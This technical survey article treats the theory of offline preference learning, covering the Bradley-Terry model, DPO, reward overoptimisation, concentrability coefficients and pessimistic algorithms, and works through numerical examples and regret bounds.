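# Single-Policy Concentrability in Offline Preference Learning, and Why Guarantees Assume Convex or Linear Policy Classes

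## Learning a policy from a fixed set of preferences

Offline preference learning methods train a language model, or any other system that picks one option out of many, on a fixed collection of comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers use these methods late in training to make a model more helpful or less harmful, partly because people can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an excellent one. "Offline" means that all the comparisons are collected before learning starts, so the learner cannot produce a new response and have it judged.

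That restriction makes training simpler. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes offline methods as often cheaper and easier to run than reinforcement learning that samples fresh responses throughout, but notes that their supervision is limited to comparisons collected beforehand. Researchers have tried to establish when such training provably produces a good model, with much of the theory adapted from offline reinforcement learning. The answers depend on which responses the comparisons cover and, less obviously, on the mathematical shape of the set of models from which the algorithm chooses.

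### Prompts, responses and comparisons

Theorists usually treat the problem as a contextual bandit, in which a decision maker sees a context and takes one action, which ends the episode. The context x is a prompt drawn from a distribution ρ, and the action a is a whole response, not a single word. A policy π, such as a language model, maps each prompt to a probability distribution π(·|x) over responses. Treating a whole response as one action simplifies the mathematics but makes the number of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so no dataset will contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

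*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup. The data come from a reference policy π_ref, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has already learned to imitate good answers. For each of n prompts, π_ref generates two responses independently, and a labeller marks one as the winner a⁺ and the other as the loser a⁻.

In practice, however, other "teacher" models often write or filter the responses, as *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) points out. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Only the company that runs a model like GPT-4 can compute the probability it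 assigned to a response, and some of the theory requires that probability.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn anything from the labels one needs a link between them and quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x,a), a number between 0 and some R_max that the learner never observes, and that the labeller prefers a to b with probability

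P(a beats b | x) = exp(r*(x,a)) / [exp(r*(x,a)) + exp(r*(x,b))] = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards make the label a coin toss. A lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time and a lead of 3 about 95%.

Only the difference between the two rewards appears on the right-hand side. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to every reward therefore leaves the probability of every label unchanged, because f(x) cancels. This means comparisons identify only the reward differences between answers to the same prompt. No number of comparisons can determine whether both answers to a prompt are very good or both very bad, or whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, since f(x) changes every policy's score by the same amount.

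The learner then picks a reward class R, the set of reward functions it is willing to consider (in practice, everything that a neural network of a given design can compute), and takes the member that makes the observed labels most probable:

r̂ = the r in R that maximises Σ log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)), with the sum over the n comparisons.

This is the maximum-likelihood reward. It amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

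### From a reward to a policy

Simply choosing the response with the highest r̂ would be reckless, because r̂ comes from a limited sample. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older two-step recipe, instead maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

E[r(x,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with a drawn from π.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). The ratio inside the logarithm, called the density ratio, is how many times as likely a response is under the new policy π as under the old policy π_ref. The parameter β > 0 controls the strength of the penalty.

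This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), averaged over prompts. The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the best policy. This argument assumes that π can be any distribution over responses. If the available policies do not include π_r, the formula no longer describes the best of them.

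The formula also makes probabilities very sensitive to differences in reward when β is small. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^10, or about 22,000.

Computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for language. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that avoids both the sum and the separate reward model. DPO follows from the solution above in three steps.

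1. Take logarithms and rearrange: r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract the same expression for a second response b. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it drops out.
3. Put the resulting difference into the likelihood above and search over policies instead of rewards: maximise Σ log σ(β log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x))).

Training on this objective needs only the probabilities that two models assign to responses already in the dataset, so it requires no sampling or reinforcement learning.

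The quantity β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) is the implicit reward of π, the reward function for which π is the optimal regularised policy. Any policy with a finite density ratio has one. Rafailov and colleagues also proved the converse. As long as π_ref gives every response some probability, each set of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one reward of this form. The change of variables therefore loses no generality, and a statement about a class of rewards can be restated as one about a class of policies.

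### Value, regret and realizability

The value of a policy is its expected true reward, J(π) = E[r*(x,a)], with x drawn from ρ and a from π(·|x). Theorists judge a learned policy π̂ by its regret against a comparator policy π*, which is J(π*) − J(π̂). The comparator can be any policy, not just the best one. A guarantee is an upper bound on the regret that holds with high probability and shrinks as n grows. Barla and colleagues bound the regret in the KL-penalised value, while Huang and colleagues bound it in the plain J and use the penalty only in training.

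The policy class Π is the set of policies from which the algorithm chooses. Papers define this set differently. Barla and colleagues let Π contain every map from prompts to distributions. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, allow every policy that gives no probability to responses that π_ref never produces. Huang and colleagues have in mind the language models that share one architecture and differ in their weights, a far smaller and far more irregular set.

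Nearly all guarantees assume realizability, which means that either the reward class contains the true reward r* or the policy class contains the optimal policy for r* under the algorithm's penalty. These two conditions are equivalent in the setting of Huang and colleagues because of the link between policies and implicit rewards. Realizability is a strong assumption, since nobody can check it for a real network and a real population of labellers. But it only requires the class to contain one particular member, and places no condition on how the other members relate to one another, such as requiring the average of two rewards in the class to be in the class too.

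### Overoptimisation

An estimated reward is wrong for some responses. Overoptimisation occurs when training moves a policy towards responses whose reward is overestimated, so the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and policies then optimised the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and later fell. A KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from the start. It acted like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be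 sensitive to their settings.

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of the penalty coefficient β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Loosening the penalty raised win rates up to a point and then lowered them. In the runs with the loosest penalties, quality peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data. Under DPO, the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in separating preferred from rejected summaries both had little or no correlation with summary quality.

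Fitting the reward more carefully, by training for longer or monitoring the loss on held-out comparisons, does not solve this problem, as a small example from Liu and colleagues shows. There is no prompt, and there are three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). Any policy with π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0 achieves the minimum loss of zero, regardless of how it divides the remaining probability between a and c. A policy that gives probability 0.5 to each therefore fits the data perfectly, but its value is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675.

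A thousand more comparisons of a with b would give a precise estimate of the ratio π(b)/π(a) but would not constrain π(c) any further. Held-out data from the same two responses would not help either. The two-step method has the same problem, because the likelihood contains no term for r(c). A neural network will still assign c a reward by generalising from its training data, but the data provide no way to check that reward. Converting the reward into a policy also magnifies errors. At β = 0.1, overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 150.

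Huang and colleagues separate overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has learned the noise in its sample and predicts badly on new examples of the same kind. A reward model can predict such examples very well and still lead a policy to worse responses, because the policy changes which responses occur. A small experiment by Gao and colleagues fits this distinction. Passing over the same comparisons four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

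Even new data help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper bound that holds for any method of fitting the reward. They assume that each response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the fraction of all responses that a given prompt makes relevant. Once K is well past log(pM), moving further from the starting policy no longer raises the bound.

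Independent rewards are a harsh assumption, since a comparison then gives no information about similar responses. Still, in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log M), which grows by about 40% over that range. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy model, a log M curve fitted marginally better, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

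Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimisation comes from a shortage of information or a fault in the algorithms, and the three-response example suggests some of each. No algorithm can learn the value of c from that dataset, but one could still put all its probability on a and earn the maximum value of 1. Barla and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO make no allowance for uncertainty. Both treat the estimated reward as exact, so they favour a response with a slightly higher estimate even when that estimate is much less certain. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the policy derived from the maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a pessimistic one comes close to the best possible rate. The pessimistic method scores each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with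 the data.

This kind of caution cannot supply missing comparisons, though, and it is useful only if it works within the set of policies available to the learner. Proving that the learned policy is good therefore requires assumptions about both what the data cover and what the policy class looks like.

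## What a concentrability coefficient measures

A concentrability coefficient measures how well a dataset covers a policy, meaning how often the responses that the policy tends to give also appear in the data. These coefficients are usually based on the density ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), and differ in how they summarise it across prompts and responses. If a reward estimate is accurate on the data, the coefficient limits how large the estimate's error can be when it is used to evaluate another policy.

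### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The L∞ coefficient is the largest density ratio over all prompts and responses:

C∞^π = max over x and a of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x).

A value of 10 means that π makes no response more than ten times as likely as π_ref does. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for contextual bandits. The definition is strict because a single response to one unusual prompt can determine the coefficient's value, however rarely π gives that response.

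The L1 coefficient instead averages the ratio over prompts and over the responses that π itself gives:

C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)].

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so C^π ≤ C∞^π. Let E_ref stand for an average over prompts from ρ and responses from π_ref. Writing C^π as an average of this kind brings in a second factor of the density ratio, which gives C^π = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]. The ratio has mean 1 under π_ref, so C^π − 1 is its variance. The L1 coefficient is therefore a rescaled χ²-divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. In the convention of Huang and colleagues,

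D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²], so C^π = 1 + 2D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

Both coefficients equal 1 for π_ref itself and are larger for every other policy.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, there is no prompt, and π_ref gives four responses, a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. A policy that always gives response a has a density ratio of 1/π_ref(a) at a and zero at the other responses, so both of its coefficients equal 1/π_ref(a). They are 2 for the policy that always chooses a₀ and 20 for the one that always chooses a₁.

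1/π_ref(a) is also the average number of draws needed to get response a. Ten comparisons contain twenty responses, so a₁ appears once on average and has a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of not appearing at all.

The coefficients differ for a policy that chooses a₀ or a₁ with probability 0.5 each. Its density ratios are 1 and 10, so the L∞ coefficient is 10 and the L1 coefficient is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 10 = 5.5.

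| Policy | L1 coefficient | L∞ coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 1 | 1 |
| Always a₀ | 2 | 2 |
| Always a₁ | 20 | 20 |
| a₀ or a₁, equal probability | 5.5 | 10 |
| All four, equal probability | 2.8 | 5 |

A policy that spreads probability over several responses can be better covered than one that always chooses any single one of them. The best-covered mixture of a₀ and a₁ chooses a₁ with probability 1/11. Its L1 coefficient is about 1.8, lower than that of always choosing a₀, because it chooses the two responses in the same proportion as π_ref.

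### Carrying a reward error from the data to a policy

Let r̂ be a reward fitted to the comparisons, with error e(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a). Adding a function of the prompt alone to r̂ changes neither the fit nor the regret, so we can shift r̂ so that e averages to zero under π_ref for each prompt.

A reward that fits well has a small mean squared error, ε² = E_ref[e²], on responses like those in the data. For the maximum-likelihood reward from a finite class R that contains r*, a standard bound shows that ε² is at most of order log(|R|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the reward range R_max, and Huang and colleagues call this growth an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is far better than another, the label almost always favors the better one, so it carries little information about the size of the gap.

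To judge a policy π, however, one needs the average error on the responses that π gives. The change-of-measure lemma connects the two:

|E_π[e]| ≤ E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √(C^π · ε²).

The equality after E_π[|e|] replaces an average over π with an average over π_ref weighted by the density ratio. The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (E[XY])² ≤ E[X²] · E[Y²]. Huang and colleagues prove a version for the difference between a response from π and one from π_ref, which is equivalent up to a constant.

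In the four-response example with ε = 0.1, the error in the estimated reward is at most 0.14 for always choosing a₀, 0.23 for the even mixture of a₀ and a₁, and 0.45 for always choosing a₁. Since ε² shrinks like 1/n, the bound for a general policy π scales like √(C^π/n). So n comparisons from π_ref give about the same bound as n/C^π comparisons of π's own responses.

The bound comes close to equality when the errors are largest on the responses where π most exceeds π_ref. Fitting a reward does not prevent this, because a response with probability 0.05 contributes only a twentieth of its squared error to ε², so a large error there has little effect on the fit.

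The L∞ coefficient supports a stronger conclusion than the L1 coefficient. In their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) prove that the mean squared error under π is at most C∞^π times the mean squared error under π_ref. The L1 coefficient controls only the mean absolute error under π. But that is enough for bounding the error in a policy's value, because the value is an average, and the smaller L1 coefficient gives the tighter guarantee.

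### How the learned policy enters the bound

Write Ĵ(π) for the value of π under the estimated reward. The regret of a learned policy π̂ against a comparator π* splits as follows:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If π̂ has the highest estimated value in a class that contains π*, the middle bracket is at most zero. The regret then comes from underestimating the comparator and overestimating the learned policy. Applying the lemma to each gives

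J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^{π*} · ε²) + √(C^{π̂} · ε²).

The comparator's coefficient is fixed, and one can choose to compete only with comparators whose coefficient is small. The coefficient of π̂ depends on the data, because the algorithm picks π̂ after processing them. Without a restriction on that choice, the only safe bound replaces C^{π̂} with the largest coefficient in the policy class, which is called all-policy concentrability. This can make the guarantee useless even when the data cover an excellent comparator almost perfectly.

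A learner can be likely to choose a policy that the data cover poorly, so the worst case is not just an artefact of the proof. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) shows this with a bandit in which the learner observes rewards directly, an easier problem than learning from comparisons. The best option always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the data. Every other option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and the data contain very few trials of each. If ten such options are tried once each, the chance that at least one gives a reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. That option then has an average reward of 1 in the data, so a learner who picks the highest average will choose it.

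More data of the same composition does not necessarily help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any sample size N of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best option receives over 90% of the samples, but picking the option with the highest average observed reward loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward. The comparator's coefficient in these bandits is at most 1.1. The loss comes entirely from overestimating the learned policy's value. Picking the highest average makes this worse because it favours options whose observed rewards happened to be too high.

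A penalty for diverging from π_ref limits the coefficient of π̂, but a KL penalty limits it only very loosely. Huang and colleagues note that the best KL-regularised policy can have density ratios as large as exp(R_max/β), up to a constant.

Pessimism deals with the overestimate directly. Suppose the learner has a score L(π) that never exceeds the true value J(π), for any policy in the class, and picks the π̂ with the highest score. Then

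J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*).

The learned policy's coefficient no longer appears in the bound, which is now the amount by which the score underestimates the comparator's value. If the score L(π) is the estimated value minus the largest error that the lemma allows, Ĵ(π) − √(C^π · ε²), this amount is at most 2√(C^{π*} · ε²). The comparator's term is twice as large as before, but the data now only needs to cover the comparator.

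This is a single-policy guarantee. The choice of π̂ does not depend on the comparator, so the inequality holds for every π* in the class at once, and the strongest bound comes from the comparator with the best trade-off between high value and good coverage. As Huang and colleagues point out, π_ref is one of these comparators, and its coefficient is 1. A policy learned with such a guarantee is therefore never much worse than the policy that generated the data.

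### How large the coefficients are for text

The probability that a language model gives to a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so density ratios also multiply across tokens. If π makes each token of a 200-token response 1.05 times as likely as π_ref does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Jiang and Xie describe this compounding for decision problems with any number of steps H. If the ratio at each step can be as large as C_A, the ratio for the sequence can reach (C_A)^H, and it stays moderate only if C_A exceeds 1 by no more than roughly 1/H. For 200 tokens, that limit is a ratio of about 1.005 per token, which compounds to 2.7.

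The L1 coefficient is often far smaller. Suppose a toy language has two tokens, and π_ref chooses between them with equal probability at each of 200 positions, while π chooses the first with probability 0.525. The response that repeats the first token 200 times has the highest ratio, 1.05^200, so the L∞ coefficient is again about 17,000. But π hardly ever produces that response. The average ratio under π is 0.525²/0.5 + 0.475²/0.5 = 1.0025 at each position, so the L1 coefficient over 200 positions is 1.0025^200, or about 1.6, which means the data cover π very well by this measure.

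Because it averages, the L1 coefficient can be much smaller than the L∞ coefficient, but not for every policy. If π chooses the first token with probability 0.6, the L1 coefficient is 1.04^200, or about 2,600, and the L∞ coefficient is around 7 × 10^15. If π instead always gives one fixed response, and π_ref gives each token of that response probability one half, both coefficients are 2^200, or roughly 10^60. A single-policy guarantee is therefore not useful for comparison with a policy that gives the single best answer to every prompt, unless π_ref already gives that answer fairly often.

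All-policy coverage is unachievable in practice for an unrestricted class. With |A| possible responses, π_ref must give at least one of them probability at most 1/|A|, so the policy that always chooses that response has a coefficient of at least |A|, which is enormous for text. A particular family of neural networks may contain no policy covered this badly, but its worst-covered member can still be very far from π_ref.

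Best-of-N sampling, however, is a useful comparator whose coefficient has a bound that does not depend on response length. It draws N responses from π_ref, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return a response a only if at least one draw produced a. Each draw produces a with probability π_ref(a|x), so the probability that at least one does is at most N · π_ref(a|x). The density ratio is therefore at most N for any response length and scoring rule.

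The L1 coefficient of best-of-N is about N/2, half its largest density ratio. Suppose all responses to a prompt are ranked by score, and u is the fraction of π_ref's probability that lies below a given response. If no single response has much probability, the density ratio of best-of-N at that response is N · u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 draws must all rank lower. Averaging the square of this over u between 0 and 1 gives N²/(2N − 1), which is about 8.3 for N = 16 and about 50 for N = 100.

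The comparator can be a policy that no one could run, such as best-of-N sampling with the true reward r*, which draws N responses and picks the one with the highest true reward. A single-policy guarantee then implies that the learned policy does nearly as well as this comparator, with an error of order √(N/n), where n is the number of comparisons, ignoring terms for the reward range and the size of the class. A few thousand comparisons could be informative about this comparator, even though they contain almost none of the possible responses.

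### Coverage through shared features

Density ratios don't account for similarity between responses. Suppose π_ref never produces a certain answer but often produces a close paraphrase of it. Both coefficients are infinite for a policy that gives the unseen answer, even though any sensible reward model would score the two alike. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that if every function in a reward class gives two responses nearly the same reward, then data on one also determine the reward of the other.

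Feature coverage takes this into account by considering only the errors that can actually occur. Both r̂ and r* belong to the reward class, so e is a difference between two of its members. The bound on |E_π[e]| therefore survives if one replaces C^π by

the largest value of (E_π[e])² / E_ref[e²] over all such differences.

Jiang and Xie use a coefficient of this form. If errors could take any shape, the maximum would be the L1 coefficient minus 1. The 1 is subtracted because e averages to zero under π_ref. A class with more structure allows fewer possible errors, so the coefficient can be smaller.

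For linear rewards there is an explicit formula. Suppose r(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩, where φ(x,a) is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. Centre the features in the same way as e, by subtracting from φ(x,a) its average under π_ref for that prompt, and call the result φ̄(x,a). Let Σ = E_ref[φ̄φ̄ᵀ], a matrix that records how much the features vary in the data, in each direction. The coefficient of π is then

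E_π[φ̄]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E_π[φ̄].

It is large if the average features of π lie in a direction in which the data vary little. Jiang and Xie emphasise that the coverage requirement is mild, because the data need to cover only the direction of the policy's mean feature vector.

An example with a single feature shows that the coefficient can be finite when the density ratio is not. Let φ be the number of worked examples in an answer. Half of π_ref's answers contain none and half contain one, while π's answers always contain two, a number that never occurs in the data. After subtracting the average of 0.5, the feature equals −0.5 or 0.5 in the data and 1.5 for π. So Σ = 0.25, and the coefficient of π is 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The error in the estimated reward of π is therefore at most three times the typical error on the data.

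That conclusion depends on the reward being linear in φ, so feature coverage replaces an assumption about the data with one about the reward class. If a second worked example makes an answer tedious, the extrapolation fails even though the coefficient is still 9.

One common variant requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be positive, so that the data vary in every feature direction. Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call this uniform feature coverage. They list it with uniform concentrability (a bounded density ratio for every policy) among the strong assumptions that theorists would like to avoid. Jiang and Xie describe this condition as weaker than a bounded density ratio in one respect, because it uses linearity, and stronger in another, because it does not depend on the policy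 being evaluated.

Zhao and colleagues use a coefficient that also works for nonlinear classes. For each response, it takes the two reward functions in the class whose disagreement about that response is largest relative to their typical disagreement on the data. It squares this relative disagreement and averages it over the comparator's responses. They note that, in general, neither this coefficient nor the density-ratio one bounds the other. The linear case illustrates both directions. For the policy with two worked examples, the density ratio is infinite and the feature-based coefficient is finite. For π_ref itself, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, while the feature-based coefficient equals the number of independent features, which may be in the thousands.

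### From covering every policy to covering one

These coefficients come from multi-step reinforcement learning, where a policy's choices also affect which situations arise later, so the data must cover situations as well as actions. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the guarantees for classical algorithms rested on two strong assumptions. For example, Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns the long-run value of each action through a series of regressions, required a bounded density ratio for every policy. It also required Bellman completeness, which means that the function class is closed under the operation that turns a guess about future value into a prediction of present value.

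Completeness is an awkward condition because enlarging the function class can break it. But a one-step problem such as preference learning has no future value to estimate, so the Bellman backup always returns the true reward function. Completeness then only requires the class to contain this function, which is realizability. The main problem that carries over from the older theory to preference learning is coverage.

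All-policy coverage is a demanding requirement for data collected for another purpose. A hospital's records, for instance, contain few cases of treatments that its doctors thought were bad. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) avoided this requirement with a pessimistic variant of fitted Q-iteration that finds the best policy within a restricted class, according to *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). The second paper studies problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Whatever the dataset covers, its pessimistic algorithm matches the best result that any algorithm could achieve with that dataset, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

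That result did not show how fast the error shrinks when the data cover only one good policy. According to Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, the explicit rate of 1/√K for K recorded episodes still relied on uniform feature coverage. They derive a rate of the same order in K, assuming that the data cover a single optimal policy and that every situation-action pair that can appear in the data does so with at least some minimum probability.

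Rashidinejad and colleagues made the single-policy coefficient central to the theory. They define C^π as the smallest number that bounds the density ratio of π everywhere, and contrast it with the older uniform coefficient, which is the largest C^π over all policies. They write C* for the coefficient of an optimal policy. When C* = 1, the data come from an expert, and the learner can imitate that expert. As C* rises, the data contain more actions that the expert would not have taken. Researchers had previously treated imitation and offline reinforcement learning mostly as separate problems, with different algorithms. C* puts both on a single scale, and a pessimistic algorithm can handle much of that scale without knowing the value of C*.

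Zhan and colleagues later gave a guarantee for multi-step problems that assumes only single-policy coverage and realizability. Earlier pessimistic methods had also needed completeness or a realizable model of the environment. The new algorithm must represent both the value and the density ratio of the target policy, so realizability must hold for both.

### Why the data must cover the comparator

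Coverage of one policy can be enough, and a standard argument with two possible worlds shows that some condition of this kind is also necessary.

Suppose a learner must choose between a familiar response with a reward of 0.5 and a response that π_ref never gives, whose reward is either 1 or 0. No comparison involves the unseen response, so the data are the same in both cases, and the learner must choose the unseen response with the same probability q. Its regret against the best response is (1 − q)/2 if the unseen response has a reward of 1, and q/2 if it has a reward of 0. These add up to 0.5, so the regret is at least 0.25 in at least one of the cases, no matter how much data the learner has.

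A pessimistic learner sets q to 0 and incurs the loss in the first world. Its single-policy guarantee still holds, because the guarantee does not cover comparators with an infinite coefficient.

When the response is rare in the data, the same reasoning gives a rate for the regret. Let π_ref give the response with probability 1/C, and let the response's reward be either 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. Of N observed rewards, about N/C concern this response, and their average has a random error of order √(C/N). If g is smaller than that, the learner cannot reliably tell which reward is the true one. With g set to about √(C/N), the learner therefore incurs regret of the same order in one of the two cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for C* ≥ 2, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below the order of √(C*/N) across all bandits with that coefficient. Their pessimistic algorithm achieves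 this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' bound for preference data also grows with the square root of the coefficient, and they believe for this reason that their bound is optimal in general.

The condition C* ≥ 2 excludes an exception that arises when there is only one prompt. If C* is below 2 in that case, the best response makes up more than half of the data. If C* is known to be below 2, a learner can pick the most common response without using the rewards, and its expected regret falls exponentially with N. No setting of the penalty in the pessimistic algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues gives the best rate both in this case and at larger values of C*. With two or more prompts, the exception no longer applies, and the best possible rate is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, where S is the number of distinct prompts.

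The factor S would make the bound useless for language models, since users rarely send the same prompt twice. It appears because this analysis places no restriction on rewards, so the learner can't use what it learns about one prompt to infer anything about another. The guarantees for preference learning replace S with the logarithm of the size of the reward class.

The class also affects how much coverage is necessary. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues state that the regret can vanish as the data grow only if the data cover an optimal policy, and that their own algorithm otherwise suffers a constant loss from the actions missing from the data. But the two-worlds argument works only if the class contains both reward functions. When rewards are linear in known features, the rewards of the familiar responses may determine the reward of the unseen one, which rules out one of the worlds. The data then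 need to cover feature directions rather than individual responses, so a learner can still estimate the reward of a response that never occurs in the data.

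## Pessimism with linear rewards and with general reward classes

The pessimistic argument so far relied on a score that never exceeds a policy's true value. Comparisons alone cannot provide such a score, because they determine rewards only up to a function of the prompt. That function cancels when we subtract the value of a fixed baseline policy μ, so comparisons can still provide a lower bound on how much better a policy is than μ.

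### A lower bound that comparisons can support

For a reward function r, let G_r(π) = E_π[r] − E_μ[r] be the gain of π over the baseline. Write G* for the gain under the true reward, which is J(π) − J(μ). Suppose the data narrow the reward class down to a set R̂ of plausible rewards, and that R̂ contains r*. The pessimistic score of a policy is its gain under the least favourable plausible reward,

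L(π) = min over r in R̂ of G_r(π),

and the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest score. The earlier argument for pessimism then carries over from values to gains. For any comparator π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = G*(π*) − G*(π̂) ≤ G*(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ G*(π*) − L(π*).

The first inequality holds because R̂ contains r*, and the second because π̂ has the highest score. By the definition of L, the last expression is the largest value of G*(π*) − G_r(π*) over all r in R̂. The regret is therefore at most the largest amount by which a plausible reward underrates the comparator. This amount is small if every plausible reward is close to r* on the data and the data cover the comparator.

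The argument still holds when the optimisation is inexact. The bound grows by the amount the learner's policy falls short of the highest score, and by the amount the learner overstates the scores because it failed to find the least favourable reward. But we have to know how large these errors are, which is the main difficulty with neural networks.

### What happens without pessimism

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao) contains a small example in which the plain maximum-likelihood reward fails. There is no prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features with true weights −1 and 0.1.

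| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The best response, a₄, never appears in the data, but its lead over a₃ can still be estimated well. That lead is the weight of the second feature, which is also the lead of a₁ over a₂, and the data contain n − 1 comparisons of those two. The estimate of the first feature's weight depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, the maximum-likelihood fit typically gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward picks a₁ or a₂, both worse than a₄ by at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for n above 500, the expected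 regret is at least 0.1.

The example works only if the data contain a single comparison between a₂ and a₃ even as n grows. If these comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, however small, the estimate would eventually have the correct sign.

A pessimistic learner does not have to wait for that. The baseline, a₃, has a score of 0. As long as the plausible set contains the true weights, the scores of a₁ and a₂ cannot exceed their true gains of −0.9 and −1, whichever way the single comparison went, so the learner never picks either. It picks a₄ once the data determine the second weight precisely enough, and its regret shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

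The failing policy in this example maximises the estimated reward alone, whereas language-model training usually adds a KL penalty. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied how much coverage DPO and two-step RLHF need with this penalty in *The Importance of Online Data*, measuring regret in the KL-penalised value. They call RLHF an online method because it samples responses from the current policy during training, although its reward model, like DPO, is trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

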